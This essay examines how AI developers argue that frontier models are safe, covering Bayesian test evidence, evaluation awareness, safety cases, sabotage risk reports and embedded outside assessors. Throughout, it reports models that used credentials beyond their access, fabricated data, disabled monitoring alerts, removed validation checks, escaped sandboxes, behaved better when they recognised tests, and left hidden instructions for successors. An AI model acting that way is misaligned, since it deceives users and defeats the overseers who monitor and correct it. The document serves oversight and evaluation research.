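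A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Even on the weaker of the two tests, a failure would raise the probability of misalignment to about 53%, because aligned models rarely fail. Weak tests are therefore worth running, as long as nobody treats a pass as equally strong evidence that the model is aligned.

### OpenAI's five claims

The table below lists the five safety claims in the appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework, with OpenAI's examples of evidence for each. The last column gives contrary evidence. Its entries for value alignment and instruction alignment are OpenAI's own examples, and the others follow from the claims.

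| Claim | Evidence OpenAI suggests | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | Tests of long-range autonomy show that the model cannot act alone in the way the threat requires | The model completes a task of that kind without help |
| Value alignment | Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) probe the limits of the model's values; records of past deployments show no significant unexpected failures | Harmful actions, including deception and scheming |
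| Instruction alignment | In large-scale use or realistic tests, the model consistently does what users want | The model tries to escape a container, or lies to appease a user |
| System oversight | Monitors catch nearly all the misbehaviour that red-teamers stage, and the system or its users stop it in time | Monitors miss an attack, or people respond too late |
| System architecture | Red-teamers attack the restrictions on the model, and testers check whether it can bypass simpler versions of them | The model gets past a restriction or obtains access that nobody granted |

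If a developer could show that a model lacks autonomous capability, that alone would show it is safe, whatever its aims. Tests give fairly good evidence of this, because a capable model would usually succeed unless it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But the claim becomes false as models improve. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could hardly have made that claim about the models involved.

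Value alignment is much harder to show. Red-teamers can establish that a model behaves well in the situations they thought of, and one clear case of scheming would refute the claim that it is aligned. But OpenAI asks only that the model "has shown sufficiently minimal indications" of such behaviour, a condition that a model would also meet if it schemed without getting caught. Records of earlier deployments have a further weakness, since an older model may have behaved well because it had fewer skills or less access.

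Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The critical review *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* goes further and argues that some improvements in Astra's behaviour may be warning signs.

Instruction alignment requires that the model consistently understand and follow its instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out every route to severe harm. Large-scale use is reasonable evidence that a model meets the first requirement, at least as far as ordinary mistakes are concerned, but a model that follows its instructions perfectly could still do harm if they have a gap.

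OpenAI's own disclosures count against the claim that the model follows instructions consistently. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that, when asked for earnings figures, looked for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. It still could not find the figures, so it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. OpenAI cautioned that such reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. That is fair, but a developer that claims consistency has to say how many exceptions it can tolerate. In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It said current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

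System oversight is easier to test because the developer does not need the model to be honest. Red-teamers can act as a misbehaving agent, or train one, and they know what the monitors should have caught. If the monitors detect hundreds of varied attacks and the system blocks them in time, a misaligned model would probably have trouble getting past it too. The main uncertainty is whether the red-teamers were as inventive as the model would be.

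The monitors also have to keep running. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover notifications from the monitoring system. It apparently wasn't trying to avoid oversight, but disabling the alerts still weakened oversight. A developer making this claim would need to test both whether the monitors can detect an attack and whether the model can interfere with them.

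The argument from system architecture is that the model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the necessary access. One test OpenAI proposes, called a canary evaluation, checks whether the model can get past easier versions of its security controls. The easier versions provide a safety margin, since a model that fails against them will probably fail against the real controls, and the developer gets an early warning if it succeeds. The test's weakness is that a model may not try its hardest when a tester asks it to escape.

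The Hugging Face attack refuted the architecture claim for the test environment OpenAI was using at the time. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems and now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests are better evidence than a description of the sandbox, because an inadequate sandbox would have a good chance of failing them. But they support the claim only while the model stays in the sandbox. A model that does useful work for thousands of employees needs files, tools and permissions, and each one weakens the argument that the model is safe because its access is restricted.

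Oversight, architecture and a lack of autonomy could each keep a misaligned model from doing harm. Value alignment and instruction alignment are claims that the model is not dangerously misaligned, and the evidence for them comes largely from watching how it behaves. A model hiding its aims could produce much of the same evidence.

### Level of assurance

Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI's plan mixes reasonable and confused ways of showing that a model is safe, and predicted that the company would therefore rely on the confused ones. He objected specifically that OpenAI does not say how much assurance it needs, puts too much weight on past behaviour, and allows one claim to be enough.

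The objection about assurance concerns OpenAI's standard for the High level, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI announced the 2025 framework, it said the document contained stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. The framework does set some. The company must identify a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set an efficacy threshold, the result the safeguard must achieve. It must also estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and note any important limitations in its evidence.

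These are the right things to ask for, and a company that did them well could answer much of Stein-Perlman's objection. But the framework gives no values for its efficacy thresholds and no maximum for the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group has to be "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't specify whether that means 80% or 99.9%. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the framework whether a monitor that catches 90% of staged attacks is good enough or far too weak.

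The choice of level matters a lot when the possible harm is this large. If a deployment has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected damage is $2 billion, compared with $20 million if the chance is 0.01%. Two members of the advisory group could both describe themselves as confident when one has 1% in mind and the other 0.01%.

A company that published a stated level of risk would have to state its assumptions, and critics could then dispute particular ones. Publishing the level would not make the company's estimates accurate. Nobody can currently calculate the probability of a disaster to two decimal places, and a company required to report 0.01% might find a way to arrive at that number.

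### When one claim is enough

OpenAI's framework requires "one or more" of the five claims to address each plausible known way a misaligned model could cause severe harm. A company could therefore use only the claim that is easiest to defend, and if that claim was wrong, it might have nothing else to rely on.

Suppose that all five claims are false for some model, and that reviewers have an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The probability that they accept at least one is:

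> 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Each review is right 90% of the time, but the process approves an unsafe model about 40% of the time. If the framework required at least two claims, that figure would fall to about 8%. When any single justification is sufficient, adding another makes the rule weaker, even though the list looks more thorough.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. A deceptive model could pass the tests for both value alignment and instruction alignment. The same reviewers, under the same pressure to release, would probably judge all five claims, and a model that can break out of a sandbox may also be able to evade a monitor. If the errors were perfectly correlated, reviewers would wrongly accept either all the claims or none of them, and the chance of wrongly accepting at least one would be only 10%. But the chance of wrongly accepting at least two would also be 10%, so requiring a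 second claim would not reduce the risk.

A second claim is therefore most useful when it would fail for a different reason than the first. Strong containment complements evidence about a model's values well, because a sandbox does not weaken when the model lies. Instruction alignment adds much less to value alignment, since both depend on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

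OpenAI's recent practice is better than Stein-Perlman predicted, at least for models in training. In November 2026, the company wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and depended heavily on security and sandboxing during research. It also uses several layers of protection so that the failure of one need not lead to disaster. But OpenAI added that alignment matters more as models gain broader access during deployment, which is also when a mistake about alignment could do the most damage.

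### The limits of counting clean trials

Even an honest, well-designed test can rule out only so much. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 30,000, the bound falls to about one in 10,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a model that carried out a million tasks a day could still fail about once a day at that rate. That would be excellent if each failure meant deleting the wrong file, but unacceptable if it meant starting a major cyberattack.

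A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their monitor catches only half of the failures, the bound when they observe none doubles from about 3/n to about 6/n, so establishing a limit of one in a million would take six million trials.

A large developer might find it harder to gather millions of varied and realistic tasks than to pay for millions of trials. Ordinary use of a model can supply these tasks, and OpenAI collects evidence from training and internal work. But a developer relying on such use learns about rare failures only after giving the model real access. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its own researchers' work may not apply elsewhere.

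A model that misbehaves rarely and on purpose is the worst case for this kind of evidence, which is why Stein-Perlman thought past behaviour could show so little. Suppose a misaligned model acts on its aims in one task in 100,000, chosen at random. It would have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without a failure, so this test would be as weak as the first one in the Bayes example. To match the second one, which a misaligned model has only a 10% chance of passing, the developer would need about 230,000 tasks.

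Those figures are still optimistic, because they assume that the model chooses at random when to misbehave. A model could instead wait until it had valuable access and weak supervision. If no test reproduced those conditions, a clean test record would be almost no evidence of how the model would behave under them.

OpenAI tries to get around this by deliberately looking for failures. It gives auditor agents (AI systems that investigate another model) a lot of computing power, and they repeatedly change tasks and environments to see what makes the model misbehave. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. In some cases, a model fabricated replacement records and did not tell the user.

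The 3/n rule does not apply to such a search, because the auditors are not sampling ordinary tasks. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the auditors' chance of finding a fault if one existed. A developer could estimate that chance by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the auditors find, although naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

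### Models that recognise tests

All these estimates depend on the model behaving in the trials as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines this assumption, and running more trials does not help. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, three million recognisable trials give an accurate estimate only of how it behaves when it knows it is in a test.

In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model reasoned in 48% of samples about how the environment would be graded and which behaviour would be rewarded or penalised. In 14% of samples, it showed awareness that the test was about alignment. Apollo concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. The measured rate of deception also depended on the prompt. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, the rate rose from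 3.4% with a weakly worded goal to 21% with a strongly worded one.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, such as how a grader will score an answer. Metagaming need not be harmful, but a model must do it to deliberately get around monitoring or training. In March 2026, Schoen (Apollo) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

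Other developers have the same problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that, according to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research found that two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize when they are being tested.

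A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out Anthropic's most recent results, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model treated its situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. A model acting as judge found a clear connection in 43% of audit transcripts. For earlier models, the figure was 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). These numbers are more worrying than a count of how often a model mentions being tested, because they concern effects on the model's behavior.

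But they do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This is cheema's main complaint, and it seems justified. A developer that knew only that 43% of its transcripts were affected could not correct its estimate of the failure rate, because it would not know whether to raise or lower it.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether a model cheats less when told it is being evaluated. The author gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat, with and without a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison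 used a single, rather artificial environment.

If these rates held more generally, one sentence in the prompt would make a test much weaker evidence of safety. A model that cheats 34% of the time would get through ten runs without cheating only about 1.6% of the time, while one that cheats 7% of the time would do so about 48% of the time. If we start from the earlier 10% suspicion and again assume that an aligned model passes 99% of the time, ten clean runs would reduce the suspicion to about 0.2% in the first case but only to about 5% in the second.

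Awareness of being tested can also make models look worse than they are. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November. They tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

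The researchers attribute this result to the models often misjudging the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would be a reason to ignore an unexpected warning. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample. But the study shows that a developer cannot simply assume that tests make its model look better behaved than it is and correct for this by a fixed amount.

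A model's mentions of testing during real work are a separate concern. A model that mistakes a real task for a test may act as though it could do no harm, and improving the tests would not prevent that.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Even a task taken from a real conversation can be recognized as a test, because the simulated tool responses may contain inconsistencies. Developers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but OpenAI has noted that metagaming may not stay visible there. A falling count could therefore mean either that the tests have improved or that the model no longer states its suspicions.

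A developer could also aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic encourages this in its document describing the character it wants its models to have. Showing that a model behaves this way would require experiments like peralice's, on many more tasks and with changes subtler than an explicit announcement. If the model's behaviour stayed the same throughout, its test results would be much more credible, even if it recognised most of the tests.

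### Adding up weak evidence

One reply is that no single piece of evidence has to be conclusive. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of several tests 50% of the time, and an aligned model 99% of the time. One pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to about 5.3%. If the tests are independent, five passes lower it to about 0.4%, which is lower than the strong test achieves in the first example.

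Developers increasingly base their safety arguments on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI says that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits together give stronger evidence than any one of them alone. It found that models that did better when tested on respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use, so a test can be wrong about how often models respect warnings and still be useful for comparing them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also intends to maintain parallel lines of argument because more realistic tests will not be enough.

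This reply is sound in principle and probably the best available answer to the limits of testing, but its strength depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are. Suppose that a fifth of misaligned models would recognise and pass every test of a certain kind, while the rest fail often enough that a misaligned model's overall chance of passing any one test is still 50%. After five passes, the estimated probability of misalignment would be about 2.3%, roughly six times the earlier figure. Further tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because almost all the remaining risk would come from models that recognise the tests.

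Reducing it further requires evidence that such a model could not easily fake. Staging attacks on the monitors, trying to break the sandbox and examining the model's internal workings all depend less, though still somewhat, on the model believing that nobody is testing it. Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models may know more about how the company monitors them than its researchers believe, which would reduce confidence in the monitors as well as in the behavioural tests.

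The record of how a developer trained its model can help too. In one of the outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes, Apollo will examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not elicit it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
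- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

A model that was good at recognising tests might pass them, but it could not change what its training had rewarded. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, good test results would be much less reassuring.

A developer combining evidence in this way would need to state what each part contributes and which failures the parts share. Otherwise, a long list of weak results can look like a strong argument. OpenAI does not yet claim to have enough evidence. In September 2026, its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed, according to The Indian Express.

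## Written risk arguments and outside review

A developer that relies on several imperfect kinds of evidence has to explain how they fit together. Some companies now do this in a written argument, which Anthropic calls a risk report and OpenAI calls a safety case. Outsiders can use it to see which assumptions the developer is relying on and to dispute specific points, although writing it does not improve the underlying tests.

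### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and adds that these can also inform decisions about internal deployment.

A safety case has to concern a particular use, because nobody can show that a model is safe in general. A developer might instead claim that its staff can use a certain model to write code for the next six months without the model copying its own weights to an outside server. It then divides that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states what could make them wrong. A much simplified version might look like this:

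| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is very unlikely to try | Alignment tests and records of internal use | The model may recognise tests, and rare attempts may not have happened yet |
| It cannot reach the weights with the permissions it has | A review of those permissions, and testers' attempts to get past them | Teams may grant new permissions later |
| Staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time | Staged attempts, with the response times recorded | A real attempt may be subtler than a staged one |

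Any one of these three sub-claims, if true, would prevent the theft, so the overall claim fails only if all three are false. Other arguments are chains, in which one false step undermines the conclusion. The last sub-claim is itself a chain, because a monitor has to flag the attempt, someone has to read the alert, and that person has to be able to stop the model in time. If each step independently works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 73% of the time.

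A good safety case shows this structure clearly, so reviewers know which parts matter most. This also makes the safety case easier to update. For example, if a team gives the model access to a new server, the developer can see that it needs to reconsider the sub-claim about permissions.

The people who write a safety case usually want its conclusion to be true, and they may look harder for support than for objections. Listing doubts helps only if someone has a reason to look for them. Anthropic therefore had a second group of its own staff criticise its first risk report, and OpenAI has proposed something similar.

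### Anthropic's first sabotage risk report

Anthropic published its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 in the autumn of 2025, after releasing the model in May. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described the work from inside Anthropic. He considered the report the first document from a leading AI developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control. Anthropic chose the weaker term "risk report" because "safety case" suggests methods backed by decades of experience and failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

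In about 60 pages, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. The company had originally planned to rest this conclusion on three largely independent arguments, much like those in the table above. The model would not be capable of catastrophic sabotage, it would not intend any, and Anthropic would catch it if it tried. Bowman explained why none of the three was strong enough by itself:

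- **Capability:** If nobody is monitoring them, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things", so the claim that they are incapable of simple sabotage has become dubious.
- **Alignment:** Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions waiting to emerge. But he did not think Anthropic could rule out rare failures, in which something in a particular context throws the model off its normal character and gives the misaligned version an opportunity to do damage.
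- **Control:** Developers know what good monitoring and intervention would involve, but neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the necessary infrastructure. Privacy and response times were still difficult problems.

Anthropic instead identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Each involved a critical action the model would have to take, such as tampering with the results of safety experiments, stealing its own weights, or sabotaging decisions in government. These actions could lead to a catastrophe, though they would not usually be one themselves. Anthropic then made a few dozen smaller claims, for example about the model's alignment or which monitoring systems would respond in a given situation. For each pathway, it wrote a couple of pages arguing from the relevant claims that the risk was low.

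This approach suits the evidence better than three broad arguments would. A monitor that looks for attempts to steal the weights may do nothing to stop a model from subtly altering an experiment, so it should count only towards the first pathway. But the result is harder to check, because a reader has to follow dozens of claims through nine arguments and notice when several depend on the same assumption. While gathering evidence, Anthropic found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, and the arguments for two or three of the pathways turned out to depend on those permissions. A mistake about them would have weakened all of those arguments at once.

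The risks from the nine pathways also add up. If each had a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total could be as high as 0.9%, and any pathway missing from the list would increase it. Bowman said the team kept refining the list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out those nine would rule out sabotage more broadly. Outside critics may be especially useful for checking this judgement, since they might think of pathways the team missed.

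The most important weakness Bowman admitted concerns rare failures, which a test record of any ordinary size cannot rule out. In the kind he described, even a model without lasting hidden aims could behave well in nearly every conversation and become dangerous in one. The consequences would depend on the model's access and on how quickly someone noticed, so the argument would have to rely more on control, which was still incomplete. Bowman concluded that it was hard to make a safety case with very high assurance from evidence about alignment.

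The report also came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model, which had already been public for months. The work took about six months. Most of the final phase went into talking to hundreds of people to find out who would see the model doing something strange in various scenarios, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would act. Bowman expected later reports to take less time because they could build on the first.

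The effort was useful whatever one thinks of the conclusion. Anthropic learned that it should fix the file permissions, and that an interpretability method it had not been prioritising could make part of the argument much stronger. A company that only listed its safeguards might not have discovered either.

### From an affirmative case to Risk Reports

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had already promised to write a case addressing the risks from misaligned goals once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work. The policy's term for this is an "affirmative case", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' policies in 2025.

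In November 2025, Anthropic committed to producing risk reports for all future models that advance the frontier, whether or not they met that trigger. The February 2026 version of the policy made published Risk Reports its main response to the danger of sabotage.

Risk Reports should reach the public more often than affirmative cases would have, and they cover models that the old trigger might have missed. They may also be more candid, because a Risk Report can describe a high risk and still be a good report. A team writing an affirmative case had to conclude that the risk was acceptable, so admitting a serious weakness meant admitting that the company had not met its own requirement.

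Anthropic's policy no longer requires an affirmative case, which was a condition the company had to satisfy. A Risk Report mostly describes the current situation. Because Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause, an unfavourable report now obliges the company to do less.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. That could mean the risk grew tenfold, say from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or that it barely changed but crossed the boundary between ratings. Readers also cannot tell from the ratings whether the model became more dangerous or the company became less sure of its tests. Evaluation awareness influenced a slightly larger share of Opus 5.5's audit transcripts than of Opus 5's. That would be a reason to trust the tests a little less, but it hardly seems enough by itself to justify a new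 rating.

A reader could check such a change if each report listed the claims that differed from the last report, the evidence behind each difference, and its effect on each pathway. It would also help if Anthropic gave a probability, even as a rough range, and stated what would have moved the rating to the next level.

### METR's reviews

Two groups reviewed the pilot report. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which had access to all the same information, checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique. METR, which Bowman said had no financial relationship with Anthropic, received a longer, unredacted version, could request information directly from many parts of the company, and wrote its own review. Both agreed that the risk was very low, though the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some of the details.

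Agreement from METR is more valuable than agreement from Anthropic's own staff, since METR had less to lose by disagreeing. METR also saw the unredacted text, so unlike ordinary readers, it could judge whether the redacted passages mattered. But METR was still reviewing Anthropic's own argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine whether a developer's own work was sound, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment can catch false statements and weak inferences, but it is less likely to reveal a problem the developer never investigated, because the reviewers start with the developer's evidence.

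METR did more of its own investigation for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR combined this with its own evaluations and other evidence, including a recent exercise in which it attacked a developer's defences from inside. It assessed the companies as a whole and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies released new models.

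Such a schedule suits misalignment risk, since a model can do harm long before its release. METR first wrote a private report for each developer, but the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The public report could therefore leave out details that METR considered important, and readers would have to trust that METR's overall judgement took them into account.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

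OpenAI began to set out its own approach on 28 September 2026, about a week after one of its models found a way onto the internet during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

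The guidelines divide the argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer would have to show that it had tried to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, that the training environment would contain the model, and that monitors would catch misaligned actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further progress. This is one of the more promising ideas in the document because developers would have to stop when evaluation awareness crossed a threshold, instead of just noting it as a caveat, though its value will depend on where OpenAI sets the thresholds.

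The review process is more detailed than the standard of evidence. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by a Chinese financial news site, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The team responds to the dissent.
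4. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

The senior leader in charge of a run would be directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. If someone discovered a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

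Giving each reviewer a veto is much safer than letting one favourable opinion settle the matter. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. But they will be reading the same document, and they all work for the company that wants the run to continue. If they all missed the same flaws, the figure would be 50%. The written dissent might help more than a fourth reviewer would, because its author is specifically assigned to find something wrong.

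The public would learn the results of investigations into serious incidents, and OpenAI would notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The safety cases would go to internal oversight bodies, and auditors would have enough access to check whether they were valid. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a full account of a company's defences could help an attacker or a misaligned model. But OpenAI could publish the main claims and the unresolved objections without the technical details.

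Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, thought the guidelines would be a large improvement if the company fully implemented them, but was not sure they would be enough (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations and expected to change them.

### Safety reviews after training

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI partly fills this gap by requiring safety reviews before each kind of deployment. By 18 November, it said it had also introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

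Each stage needs a new argument because the old one may no longer apply. During research, OpenAI can argue that a model would do little harm even if it were misaligned, because it has no live access to the internet. Once employees start using the model for practical work, it may need much of the access that the earlier argument assumed it lacked. A safety case for training is therefore poor evidence that internal deployment is safe, even if the model hasn't changed.

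OpenAI has not explained in comparable detail what a deployment review must contain or what result would block a model's release. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to those bodies. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. As written, the veto in the training guidelines is stronger than anything OpenAI has described for deployment.

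### The four outside assessors

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers, but it is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a company broke a promise.

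The case for embedding outside evaluators is that they otherwise arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Testing the final version also reveals little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts.

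On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The table below draws mainly on the terms Zvi Mowshowitz collected.

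| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and duration | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI selects the staff and may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during the run, records of what it did, and monitoring records | One run only; the scope of a broader assessment of monitors is not yet agreed |
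| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests and safety case documents; both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027 | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers will work with OpenAI's models and systems | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

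Apollo Research has the clearest plan. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo defined subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. It argued that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently make all four of a set of claims about training, testing, internal deployment and monitoring. Apollo will examine these claims at OpenAI.

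This is a much stricter standard than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which accepts "one or more" of five claims. Under Apollo's approach, a developer would need to support all four claims to have a safe basis for continuing. This requirement makes particular sense because the claims depend on each other. A clean record from internal deployment is reassuring only if monitors would have detected an attempt, so the claim about deployment loses most of its support if the claim about monitoring is false.

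It may also be too strict for current models. Apollo's claim is that no attempts at subversion occurred during internal deployment, even in tasks that nobody reviewed, but an assessor can establish only that it found none. If Bowman was right that developers cannot rule out rare failures, a fair assessment might have to leave this claim unresolved. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a difficult case that OpenAI reported, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This happened before deployment, so it would not contradict the claim about internal use, but it is hard to reconcile with a confident claim that training did not encourage subversion.

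METR's assignment is narrower but allows more freedom. METR looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and it can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of review a robustness assessment. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

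Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's alignment tests. If the tests covered the wrong situations, a good score on them would add little to a safety case, and outsiders may find it easier to establish whether the tests have this flaw than whether the model is aligned. In the follow-up planned for 2027, Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions.

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's. Its tools may help OpenAI find problems that other methods miss, but the public will depend on what Goodfire can and chooses to publish. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, although declining the offer is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

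The assessors have had little time to reach conclusions. Even if Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would not end until mid-March 2027.

### What Apollo may see and publish

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data and results from training runs, and let it question intermediate versions of the models. According to UA.News, this access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and certain periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information might be unfavourable.

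That promise is valuable but hard to enforce. Nearly everything inside an AI company is commercially sensitive in some way, so OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to protect a document that also embarrasses it. Apollo may be unable to tell whether OpenAI is protecting the document mainly because it is sensitive or because it is embarrassing.

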